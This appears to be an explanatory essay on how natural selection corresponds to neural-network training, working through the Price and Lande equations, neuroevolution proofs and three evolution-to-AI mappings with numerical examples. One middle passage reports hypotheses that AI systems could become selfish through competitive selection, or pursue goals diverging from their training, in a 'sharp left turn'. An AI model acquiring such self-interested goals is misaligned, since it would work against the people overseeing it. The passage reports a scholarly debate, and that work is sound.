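# Evolution and machine learning: where selection on populations and training by gradients correspond and where they differ

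## The two processes and the ways they are matched

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave. Biologists use it to explain why organisms fit their surroundings so well. Engineers use gradient-based training to make most of today's artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. A computer measures how far a network's output is from what the engineers want, slightly changes the numbers inside the network to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times.

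Evolution and training both produce complex, working systems through small steps, without anyone specifying the result part by part. This similarity has led many people to reason from one to the other. Some have used the evolution of the human brain to predict how machine intelligence will arrive, and others have used what humans want to predict what trained systems will want. All such arguments depend on a choice, often unstated, about which part of evolution corresponds to which part of training.

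### Natural selection

The best-known statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In his 1970 version, quoted by Arthur (2026) in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to future generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds the same core of variation, heredity and fitness differences in the short summaries that biologists and philosophers commonly use. Some writers use "natural selection" for only one contributor to this process. The wider usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls "capacious", covers the whole cycle and is the relevant one for a comparison with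 training.

Take a hundred finches, twenty with long beaks and eighty with short ones, and suppose that every chick has its parent's type of beak. (Real finches mate, and many genes affect a beak, but the simplification does no harm here.) A short-beaked bird leaves one surviving chick on average and a long-beaked bird one and a half. When the parents have died there are 30 long-beaked birds and 80 short-beaked ones, so the long-beaked share has gone from 20% to about 27%. A generation later the numbers are 45 and 80, and the share is 36%. Arthur gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of the long-beaked type and *s* its advantage in fitness (here 0.5), then the change in one generation is

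Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

When *p* is 0.2, this equals 0.073, the increase in the first generation. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when one type is rare, so for a modest advantage the change is fastest when the two types are about equally common. The change stops when one type is gone.

Fitness here means the expected number of offspring, which is 1.5 for the long-beaked birds and 1 for the other type. Relative fitness is fitness divided by the population average. In the first generation the average is 1.1, so the long-beaked birds have a relative fitness of 1.36. In the second generation their fitness is still 1.5, but the mix of birds has changed, which raises the average to 1.14 and lowers their relative fitness to 1.32.

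The population changed because its members left unequal numbers of descendants, not because any bird's beak grew. It would not have changed in this way if any one of Lewontin's conditions had been missing. Selection would have had nothing to act on if all the beaks had been alike, and each season's gain would have been lost at the next hatching if the chicks' beaks had been unrelated to their parents'.

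Biologists separate the genotype, the genetic information that an organism inherits, from the phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from it. Birds survive a drought because of their phenotypes, but they pass on their genotypes. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, stress that the genome encodes cellular processes rather than the finished organism, and that these processes build the organism partly in response to its surroundings. This affects what in a neural network could count as a genome, as discussed below.

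Chance also changes the mix. A storm might kill eleven long-beaked finches and two short-beaked ones for reasons unrelated to their beaks. Biologists call this drift. Whether drift satisfies Lewontin's conditions depends on the wording. His 1985 wording, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires only that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. They do after the storm, so drift qualifies. Arthur prefers the 1970 wording and reads its "rates" as probabilities, which rules drift out. Defining fitness as an *expected* number of offspring also rules it out.

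In a fitness landscape, each point is a possible genotype, its neighbours are one mutation away, and its height shows its fitness. Under selection, a population tends to move uphill. Arthur shows how much small steps matter with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins: a lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, that opens at only one phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until the whole phrase appears would take about 10²⁵ years, but leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter cuts this to about ten minutes. This landscape is far easier to climb than a real one because it has a single peak and every correct letter helps at once.

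The example has only one lock, though, and it never reproduces, so it does not meet Lewontin's conditions. Arthur therefore proposes a broader category, cumulative selection, for any system whose features vary, whose states differ in how long they last, and whose present state resembles its recent ones. He places neural network training in that category, but acknowledges the objection that the changes made in training are not purely random.

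### Training a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program in which many simple units, or nodes, pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight (Baxter, 2025, *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*). Typically a unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. People choose the arrangement of the units, called the architecture. The weights then determine what the network does with a given input. A large language model has billions of weights.

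To train a network, engineers first define a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from what they want. Arthur remarks that a biologist might prefer to flip the sign and call it fitness. The gradient of the loss is the direction in the space of weights in which the loss rises fastest, so the computer moves the weights a small distance the other way. In symbols, the update is *s* → *s* − η∇L, where *s* stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Consider a network with one weight, which multiplies its input by that weight. For an input of 2, the output should be 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about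 2.1. Unlike the two generations of finches, these two steps changed a single thing, and nothing died or multiplied.

Backpropagation finds the gradient efficiently, even with billions of weights, by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. Baxter doubts that animal brains do anything similar, because adjusting a single weight this way takes information from across the entire network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a random sample of the data, so each step takes little computation but is somewhat noisy.

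A language model's training starts with pretraining on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it. The loss is high when the network gives the actual next token a low probability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, puts the pretraining text for Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens. The weights begin as random numbers and end up holding both facts and skills. One of these skills is in-context learning, which means that the trained model can often do a new task after being shown a few examples or an instruction in its input, with no change to its weights.

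Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes rewards that can be objective, as in mathematics and programming, from the more subjective rewards that come from human feedback (interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). The weights still change by gradient steps, but the signal now comes from rewards, and the model generates much of its own training material through its attempts.

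Other training methods borrow directly from biology. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes the next population from mutated and often recombined copies of the better ones. An evolution strategy makes randomly perturbed copies of a network's weights, scores them, and moves the weights towards the copies that did better. These methods overlap with gradient methods. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that one family of evolution strategies follows a gradient of expected fitness, and that the Price equation, a general identity for how a population's average trait changes, leads to a similar result for selection itself.

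### Three mappings

Three ways of matching evolution with AI recur in the literature. In *weights as genome*, training corresponds to evolution. In *weights as brain*, training corresponds to an animal's learning during its life. In *models as organisms*, whole AI systems are the members of a population, and training is one of the things that happen between generations.

| | Weights as genome | Weights as brain | Models as organisms |
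|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | The weights | Architecture, learning rule and reward | Whatever a successor takes over: weights, code or training data |
| Organism | The network as it runs in one session | One network, from random weights to the end of training | A whole AI system |
| Generation | One training step | One complete training run, after which people revise the code | One round of copying, modification and replacement |
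| Mutation | The change to the weights in that step | A change to the code | Fine-tuning, redesign or a copying error |
| Fitness | Low loss or high reward | The engineers' verdict on the trained network | The number of copies or successors |
| Environment | The training data and tasks | The data and tasks in which the network learns | Laboratories, customers, rival systems and available computers |

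In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman argues that a network's weights correspond to a genome. "Gradient descent is analogous to human evolution," he writes. Because a child is born with billions of years of selection behind it, he thinks the fair counterpart to the child's learning is what a model does in context. A network sees several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever does, needs a large dataset to acquire a skill that a human picks up from a handful of examples, and can become much worse at one task when trained on another. Some critics take this as proof that the whole approach is inadequate, but on Buckman's mapping the need for data is not evidence of a defect. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) formalizes the same correspondence, with the weights as genotype and the states of the neurons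 as phenotype.

Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, leans the same way when he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". Patel objects that human DNA comes to about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse, so evolution must have passed down a way of learning and left the rest to be learned. "Literally, the weights of the model are a brain," he says, and no brain exists in a sperm or an egg. Karpathy largely concedes this, as does Buckman, who admits in a footnote that language models already have more parameters than the size of human DNA would suggest. The objection is a good argument against treating weights and genes as the same sort of record, but it does less to weaken Buckman's narrower point that a newborn brain, unlike an untrained network, is not a blank slate.

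In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, compares a model's weights to a brain. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind.) His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code people wrote to train and run the program, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained program playing the game. Engineers take the place of evolution, and Byrnes concludes that people will probably write the learning algorithm of a future AGI rather than use an automated search to find it.

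The switch has large consequences for arguments about goals. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* attacks the common argument that, because evolution is like a loss function and humans do not want to minimise that loss, AIs will not want to minimise theirs. This argument treats humanity as a single system, trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects that description in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*: "Humans in the ancestral and modern environments are different 'training runs'." If a person's own life is the training, then someone born today learned from different data than an ancestor did, and no trained system has changed its behaviour after deployment. The same facts about humans therefore count as evidence about AI only if humanity is treated as a single trained system.

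Part of this dispute is about biology. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) asks why people compare the two processes. Byrnes answers that evolution mostly produces an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He adds that another school, in which he includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, thinks such learning matters less. The more of an adult mind the genome fixes in advance, the stronger the case for comparing training with evolution. Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because models start with random weights, whereas brains start with a great deal of structure, and models need trillions of words, which people do not. That description is sensible, but it does not justify assuming that a conclusion about evolution or human learning also holds for pretraining.

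Treating models as organisms supports a different kind of claim. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already undergo natural selection through "competitive pressures among corporations and militaries" and will become selfish as a result. The essay *The Selfish Machine*, which quotes him, shows how much this mapping matters, because it began by assuming that selfishness comes from natural selection and that machines would therefore escape it. According to a philosophical paper with the same title, optimists say that the comparison between AI and evolved aliens breaks down at this point. The optimists are considering how engineers make a single model, while Hendrycks is considering which models have successors.

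Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model which copies its own weight file exactly has replicated but cannot evolve, because the copies do not differ. By that standard, a company that puts one model on a million servers has not produced evolution either. In the AI market, a developer who makes several variants, keeps those that customers like and builds the next ones from them comes much closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions, with people doing the copying, as they do for wheat. Hintze would still distinguish this from self-replication. Selection can improve things that do not copy themselves, as when engineers use genetic algorithms to improve bus schedules.

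In another mapping, Erden and Faltings describe the random starting weights of a single network as a pool of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns and shrinks the others. They note that no new variation enters the pool, so the mapping is a poor match for evolution, which depends on new mutations.

### Two meanings of "selection acts on populations"

People often contrast evolution with training by saying that selection acts on populations. For the finches, this means that the mix of individuals shifted because of differences between birds; the flock did not compete as a group. The phrase can also mean group selection, in which some groups persist or multiply more than others because of traits of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the identity and status of the units of selection as a very active area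 of disagreement, and attributes some of the controversy to a failure to distinguish different questions.

Selection within groups and selection between groups can favor opposite traits. Suppose that some finches strip every bush of its seeds while others leave enough for regrowth. On any one island, the greedy birds raise more chicks, so greed spreads there. But an island of greedy birds may run out of food, and birds from a more sparing island may then settle the empty ground. Whether greed increases overall depends on how fast each kind of selection proceeds and how often birds move between islands.

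Both occur in AI development. A laboratory that trains twenty variants of a model and keeps the best has shifted the mix of individuals. If a firm fails because its models work badly together, and a rival's models take over its customers, selection has acted between groups. Selection on a population can be expected to produce cooperation only if groups compete or some other mechanism makes cooperation benefit the individual. Without either, a shift in the mix can harm the group. On the greedy island, for example, the finches that leave the most offspring also bring the whole flock closer to starvation.

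## When selection on a population follows a gradient

Selection changed the mix of finches without altering any bird, whereas training altered a single weight, with no population involved. The same equation can still describe both. Researchers in biology, physics and philosophy have proved several such results, each under its own conditions, and anyone reasoning from evolution to training has to check whether those conditions hold.

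### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published the basic identity in 1970. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, Frank (2025) derives it from little more than the definition of an average.

Suppose that type *i* makes up a share qᵢ of a population and has the trait value θᵢ. Its relative fitness is wᵢ, so its share in the next generation is qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ. Copying may also alter the trait, from θᵢ to θᵢ′. The old average was Σqᵢθᵢ and the new one is Σqᵢ′θᵢ′. The difference between them splits into two sums:

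Δθ̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σqᵢ′(θᵢ′ − θᵢ).

The sum with qᵢ′ − qᵢ in it holds every type's trait fixed and counts only the change in shares, which is selection. The other sum holds the shares at their new values and counts what happens to the trait between parent and offspring, which is transmission. Because qᵢ′ − qᵢ equals qᵢ(wᵢ − 1), and relative fitness averages 1, the selection sum is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait. It is positive when types with high trait values tend to leave more offspring. Biologists usually write the equation as

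Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ),

where E stands for the population average.

Suppose a trait has the values 0, 1 and 2, at frequencies of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, with relative fitnesses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The average trait is 1. Multiplying each frequency by its fitness gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the next generation, which raises the average to 1.1. The variance of the trait was 0.5, and relative fitness rises by 0.2 for each unit of the trait. Their product is 0.1, which equals the change in the average. The product always equals the change due to selection, because the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against trait is the covariance divided by the variance. If copying also lowered every offspring's trait by 0.03, the transmission term would be −0.03 and the new average 1.07.

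The same rule applies to the finches. If a long beak counts as 1 and a short one as 0, the average trait is the share of birds with long beaks. When that share is 0.2, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The long-beaked birds' advantage in relative fitness is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. Multiplying the variance by this advantage gives an increase of 0.073, the same as Arthur's formula gave.

The Price equation is an identity, so it always holds, for finches and for anything else that has shares and averages. But it is not enough by itself to predict much. In the three-type example, the variance drops to 0.49 after one round of selection, and calculating the next round requires new relative fitnesses, which the equation does not supply.

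### Lande's equation

Because organisms have many traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, M, which records how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. The slope becomes a list of slopes, f, one for each trait with the others held constant. The selection term is the product Mf.

In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande turned these slopes into a gradient. He assumed that the traits follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If an individual's fitness also does not depend on who else is present, then

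Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, W̄ is average fitness, and ∇ln W̄ is the direction of change in the average traits that would raise the logarithm of average fitness fastest. G is the part of the covariance matrix that offspring reliably inherit.

For a single trait that follows a bell curve of variance V, shifting the curve a small distance δ to the right changes the number of individuals at trait value z by the fraction (z − z̄)δ/V, so individuals above the average become more common and those below it rarer. Average fitness therefore changes by the fraction Cov(w, z)δ/V. The gradient of ln W̄ is then Cov(w, z)/V, and multiplying it by V gives the selection term of the Price equation. Selection on a normally distributed population therefore follows this gradient exactly. However, the gradient is that of a fitness landscape averaged over the spread of the population,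 which removes narrow bumps and pits. It matches the gradient at the average individual, the kind a computer calculates for a network, only when the population is narrow compared with the features of the landscape.

The matrix also makes selection behave differently from plain gradient descent. Suppose that two traits vary independently, with variances of 0.04 and 0.0001, and that fitness rises with each at a slope of 0.5. In one generation, selection moves the more variable trait by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 and the other by only 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.04 would have moved both by 0.02. Selection would not move a trait that did not vary, however useful a change would be.

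Correlation between traits can even make one of them change in the direction that lowers fitness. If the same two traits have a covariance of 0.001, and fitness falls with a slope of −0.5 as the less variable trait rises, that trait changes by 0.001 × 0.5 − 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00045. It increases because individuals with more of it also tend to have more of the other trait, which selection favours.

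Selection also uses up the variance it depends on, whereas a learning rate falls only if an engineer lowers it. Frank observes that when selection is strong, better variants crowd out the rest. This slows further progress in the same direction until mutation restores the variety, which can take a long time.

### The force-metric-bias law

Frank keeps the product Mf and asks what else could stand in for M and f. His "force-metric-bias law" is

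Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f pushes the parameters towards better performance. The metric M rescales that push separately in each direction. The bias b covers systematic changes that do not come from the force, such as the transmission term in the Price equation, and ξ is noise that averages to zero.

Getting from a population to a single network takes one more step. As a population becomes concentrated around its average, the regression slopes in f approach the ordinary gradient at that point. The variances also shrink towards zero, which would stop the population from changing, so M has to come from somewhere else, such as an engineer's choice of learning rate. Frank justifies the substitution by pointing out that the change depends only on the values of the terms, not on whether a population or a programmer supplied them.

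He can then compare the common training methods. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. In the one-weight network described earlier, the gradient was −16 at a weight of 1, and gradient descent moved slowly towards the right answer of 3. The curvature there is 8, so Newton's method moves the weight by 16/8 = 2 and reaches 3 in one step. Adam, a widely used refinement of SGD, keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the direction they have been going. It also keeps an average of the squared gradients and takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large or noisy.

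| | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of the traits | Slope of fitness on each trait | Systematic change from parent to offspring | Drift |
| SGD | Learning rate, equal for all weights | Gradient | None | Error from sampling the data |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None | None |
| Adam | Learning rate divided by the typical size of each weight's recent gradients | Gradient | Momentum | Error from sampling the data |

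The law's weakness is that any change can be written in this form. If someone replaced a network's weights with random numbers, the bias term could account for the entire change and the law would still hold. Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says that it is not an empirical hypothesis. He values it for the connections that the notation reveals. For example, the biologist's covariance matrix and the inverse curvature in Newton's method both determine how far to move in a given direction for a given push. He argues that the same few mathematical quantities recur in separate fields because many algorithms are ways of seeking the largest gain in performance for a given distance moved. Techniques for estimating curvature might therefore help biologists, and ideas about hierarchies of populations might help engineers.

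In *Direct From Darwin*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer grants that the unification is powerful but calls it "taxonomic rather than generative", because it sorts an algorithm into parts without identifying any pattern of mutation, reproduction and death that could produce them. He objects in particular that the noise term is included only to complete the formula and is not derived from a model of drift.

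Frank's defence is fair, since a classification can be useful without being refutable. But the law is not evidence that trained networks will resemble evolved organisms, because it would hold whether or not they did. Such evidence has to come from results that specify a particular process and derive its outcome.

### Frequencies that climb

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, start from the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in continuous time:

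dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F).

Here pᵢ is the frequency of type *i*, fᵢ its growth rate and F the average growth rate of the population. Types become more common if they grow faster than average and less common if they grow slower. The model assumes an infinite population, a finite number of types, constant growth rates, and no mutation or drift.

Under these assumptions the population follows a natural gradient. For an ordinary gradient, a change of 0.01 in a frequency is the same distance whatever the starting frequency. The natural gradient measures distance by Fisher information, which reflects how easily an observer could tell two populations apart from samples of each. In a population of two types, if one goes from 1% to 2%, the squared distance, Σ(Δp)²/p, is about 0.0101. If it goes from 50% to 51%, the squared distance is 0.0004. With distance measured this way, the replicator equation is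 exactly the steepest ascent of average fitness. A rare type's share of the population grows slowly in absolute terms because even a small change in that share is a large distance.

Selection here moves the list of type frequencies up the gradient. No individual changes and no new type appears, so the ascent ends when the best type already present has taken over.

For something closer to training, Otwinowski and LaMont assume that the traits are normally distributed and that fitness is roughly quadratic across the range of the population, as it is near a smooth peak. After a time *t*, the average trait has then moved by

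μₜ − μ₀ = (V₀⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹∇f,

where V₀ is the starting covariance matrix, C the curvature of the landscape and ∇f the gradient of fitness at the starting average. In the one-weight problem, let fitness be minus the squared error, and imagine a population of networks whose weights average 1 with a variance of 0.05. The average at first moves at a rate of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 per unit of time, which was the size of the first training step with a learning rate of 0.05. By *t* = 1 the average weight is 1.57, by *t* = 10 it is 2.6, and it eventually approaches 3, the point that Newton's method reached at once. Selection over a short time thus resembles gradient descent, and selection over a long time resembles Newton's method.

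The long-run half of that statement is unlikely to hold in practice, because the correct weight lies about nine standard deviations above the starting average. No population of realistic size would contain a network so extreme, and selection alone cannot create one. Otwinowski and LaMont point out more generally that strong selection leaves too few distinct variants for a bell curve to describe, so the match with Newton's method fails even on a perfectly quadratic landscape.

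### One network, mutated at random

Selection cannot create new variants, so mutation supplies them. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021) that a very simple process of random mutation amounts to gradient descent, without anyone calculating a gradient.

The computer mutates one network by adding a random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², and calculates the change in loss. It keeps any mutation that leaves the loss the same or lower. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old weights. Then it tries another mutation.

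The proof relies on the fact that a random mutation is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. When mutations are very small, the loss changes almost linearly over the distance they cover, so if one mutation lowers the loss, its opposite raises it by almost the same amount. The computer accepts the harmful one slightly less often, and the shortfall is proportional to the slope. Over many mutations, the weights therefore drift against the gradient. As the mutation size approaches zero, the process becomes gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the computer rejects every harmful mutation, the average step points the same way, but its length is σ/√(2π) no matter how steep the slope is. Engineers call this variant clipped gradient descent.

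The proof covers a network of any architecture, provided that its loss depends only on its weights. Whitelam and colleagues also tested how well the match holds for mutations of finite size. They trained a network of 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. A deep network with 7,489 weights gave the same result with 100 runs. In a test with β = 1,000, however, individual runs bore little resemblance to the gradient-descent path, which appeared only in the average.

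The theorem is sound, and it usefully shows that random mutation and gradient descent are related. But it bears less on natural selection than the word "neuroevolution" suggests, because only one network exists at a time and it never reproduces. Whitelam and colleagues stress that the result needs no population. Like Dawkins's lock, the process therefore fails Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The rule for accepting mutations also differs from what happens in nature. Otwinowski and LaMont cite a standard model of a finite population with rare mutations, in which a mutant with a 1% advantage dies out 99 times in 100, whereas the computer would always have kept it.

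According to *Direct From Darwin*, Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) stayed closer to biology. They built a class of algorithms from the Gillespie–Orr model, which population geneticists use to describe how a population moves from one genotype to a fitter mutant. In a limiting case, these algorithms become SGD. Machine-learning researchers are interested in "flat minima", regions where the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. Experiments with digital organisms had found that high mutation rates favour similarly flat regions of the fitness landscape over higher but sharper peaks. The equivalence let Kucharavy and colleagues treat the two findings as counterparts. However, it covers only the plainest SGD, with the same learning rate in every direction, and includes no counterpart to Lande's covariance matrix.

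### One line of descent

Grimmer sets out to derive both the matrix and the noise from a model of a living population. His organisms reproduce asexually and have genotypes that are lists of continuous numbers, like a network's weights. Fitness depends on an individual's genotype and the environment but not on which other genotypes are present. Mutations are normally distributed with the same fixed variance, μ², in every direction, regardless of which changes would be useful. He then considers a group whose genotypes are normally distributed over a range that is narrow compared with the features of the fitness landscape. The next generation is also approximately normal, but its average genotype has moved by V∇log F, where V is the group's covariance matrix and F is fitness, and its variance has grown by μ² in each direction. The change in the average is a step of gradient ascent on log F,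 with V as the learning rate.

The growth in variance causes a problem, because after enough generations the group will no longer be narrow. Grimmer therefore follows only a randomly chosen part of it. Suppose that the heights of a country's people have a variance of 50 and that the variance within every town is 40. The average heights of the towns must then have a variance of 10. Anyone who switches from studying the country to studying a random town has removed 10 units of spread and taken on 10 units of uncertainty about where the average lies. In the same way, whatever variance he removes from the group must return as random movement of its average. If W is the variance of that movement and V′ is the group's variance in the next generation, then

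W = μ² − (V′ − V).

Suppose that μ² is 0.0001. If the learning rate stays at 0.01, the noise has a variance W of 0.0001. Lowering the learning rate to 0.009 raises W to 0.0011. Raising the learning rate reduces W, but W cannot be negative, so the learning rate can grow by at most 0.0001 in a generation. V also must not depend on the gradient at the group's present position, because the choice of how to divide the population comes before the random draw that determines this position.

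Grimmer proves that SGD with this noise follows one line of descent in an asexual population. Simulating every line and weighting each by how well it had reproduced would give the whole population. V can be any matrix that meets the conditions, so the proof also applies to many refinements of SGD and to versions of Newton's method.

Ordinary training satisfies the noise relation only when the mutation rate is zero and the learning rate is constant. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the relation then requires extra noise that they do not add. The error from sampling the data cannot supply this noise, because in this model it corresponds to each generation meeting a slightly different environment.

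A single training run also corresponds to a single line of descent, and the theorem recovers the population only from all the runs together. Grimmer gives an extreme example in which the modeller follows just one individual in each generation. The group then has no variance for selection to act on, so its genotype changes at random. Selection appears only later, when the modeller weights the lines. By Grimmer's definition this is still a faithful simulation of evolution, even though no individual run shows any selection.

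Grimmer and Frank disagree about momentum. Frank's law includes it as a bias. In Grimmer's model it is impossible, because a population on flat ground can move only by drift, whereas Adam keeps moving in its old direction. The disagreement is about mutation. A population could keep moving as Adam does if its offspring tended to differ from their parents in the direction of past progress, but blind mutation rules that out. Grimmer therefore modifies Adam to stretch the population's variance along the direction of past gradients instead of adding those gradients to the step. The step is the same as Adam's if the present gradient points the same way as the past ones, and momentum has no effect if the present gradient is at right angles to them (in the geometry set by Adam's rescaling). He also makes the scaling depend only on earlier gradients and adds the required noise.

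He tested the altered Adam on a standard problem, a narrow, curving ridge in two dimensions. Noisy gradient ascent wandered because the narrow ridge limited it to steps much smaller than the mutations. The altered Adam climbed the ridge, as the original did. The repair can therefore leave the algorithm effective, although success in two dimensions is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights.

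### Where the match breaks

All these derivations of a gradient assume that a type's fitness does not depend on which other types are present. When it does, selection can lower average fitness, as it does with the greedy finches. Suppose that greedy birds make up a share *g* of the birds on their island and leave 1.5 − *g* offspring each, while sparing birds leave 1.2 − *g* each. A greedy bird always leaves 0.3 more offspring than a sparing one, so greed spreads. As it spreads, the average number of offspring, 1.2 − 0.7*g*, falls from 1.2 when no bird is greedy to 0.5 when all of them are.

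Selection here can still be described as following a gradient if another quantity always rises, such as the share of greedy birds. No such quantity exists when three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The population can then return to an earlier mix, which would be impossible if a quantity determined by the mix had risen at every step.

Training on a fixed body of text meets the assumption, because the loss for a given set of weights does not depend on what other networks exist. Competition between AI companies violates it, because the number of customers a model attracts depends on what its rivals offer. The proofs therefore give some support to *weights as genome*, at least as an account of a single training step, but no reason to expect a market of competing models (*models as organisms*) to follow any gradient.

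Selection also stops following the gradient when a population splits. At a saddle point the fitness landscape is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. Suppose a trait varies along one of the rising directions, with values of −1, 0 and 1 at frequencies of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and fitnesses of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2. The slope of fitness on the trait is zero, and the average trait stays at 0. Yet the middle type falls from 50% of the population to 40% and then 31%, and eventually almost every individual is at one extreme or the other. A single network at that point would stay there because its gradient is zero, or move to one side after a slight nudge. Newton's method can settle at a saddle because it solves for points where the gradient is zero. Otwinowski and LaMont show that a normally distributed population cannot, since its spread keeps growing in the directions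 where fitness curves upwards. Once the population has divided, however, it is no longer normally distributed, and almost no individual has the average trait.

Sexual reproduction adds a difficulty that Grimmer avoids by assuming asexual organisms. Suppose two genes work well only in matching versions, so that AB and ab each have a fitness of 1.2 while Ab and aB have 0.8. If half the population is AB and half is ab, average fitness is 1.2. With random mating, half the pairs combine an AB with an ab, and if the genes mix freely, half the offspring of those pairs are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore Ab or aB, and average fitness falls to 1.1 before selection acts on them. The Price equation still holds, with the loss in its transmission term, but the population has not followed the gradient. Otwinowski and LaMont note that recombination can preserve a population's average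 fitness and covariance when genes do not interact, but in most fitness landscapes they do. For their own optimisation algorithm, they therefore invented an artificial form of recombination that preserves both the average and the covariance of the traits.

Large mutations also break the match. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues requires opposite mutations to have opposite effects, which is no longer true when a mutation is large enough to reach a point where the slope is different. In their account, the network can still learn with somewhat larger mutations, though not by gradient descent, but very large ones prevent it from learning in any reasonable time. Larger mutations are sometimes an advantage, because gradient descent without noise stops at the top of a low hill, where the gradient is zero, while a mutation of the right size can land on a higher hill across the valley. Mutations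 small enough for the equivalence to hold can't cross the valley in one jump.

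## Variation: random mutation and computed gradients

Whitelam and colleagues found that random mutation can reproduce gradient descent, but in their harder test only the average of many runs did so. Backpropagation follows the same path in a single run because it computes the gradient instead of relying on random changes.

### Blind and directed variation

Biologists call mutation blind, or random, only in the sense that the chance of a mutation occurring does not depend on whether it would help the organism. Some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, and stress can raise an organism's whole mutation rate. But a drought that favours long beaks does not make mutations for long beaks more common than mutations for short ones.

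Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, tested whether bacteria become resistant to a deadly virus because of contact with it. They grew many separate cultures from a few cells each, exposed every culture to the virus and counted the resistant colonies. Most cultures had few or no resistant bacteria, but a handful had a great many. That pattern arises when a mutation occasionally happens early in a culture's growth, before any virus is present, and the mutant cell has time to leave many descendants. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, every cell would have had the same small chance of acquiring it, and the counts would have been similar across cultures.

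Mutations are blind in the sense that they arise without regard to their usefulness, but they can still produce complex, orderly changes. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation for a New...*, emphasise the genes that switch other genes on and off. A small change in one of these can start an entire building process in a new place. For example, biologists have induced fruit flies to grow extra eyes where eyes don't normally form, and these eyes are intricate but of no use to the fly.

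Backpropagation calculates which changes to a network's weights would reduce its error, and training makes those changes for that reason. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, 2, and then by another, 1. For an input of 1 the output is 2, but it should be 6. For small changes, the squared error falls at a rate of 8 per unit increase in the output. Raising the later weight by one unit adds 2 to the output, so its gradient is 2 × −8 = −16. Raising the earlier weight by one unit adds 1, so its gradient is −8. Both calculations use the same −8, which the computer calculates only once. In a deep network, this reuse lets one backward pass find the gradient for every weight. That pass takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards, whereas testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion runs.

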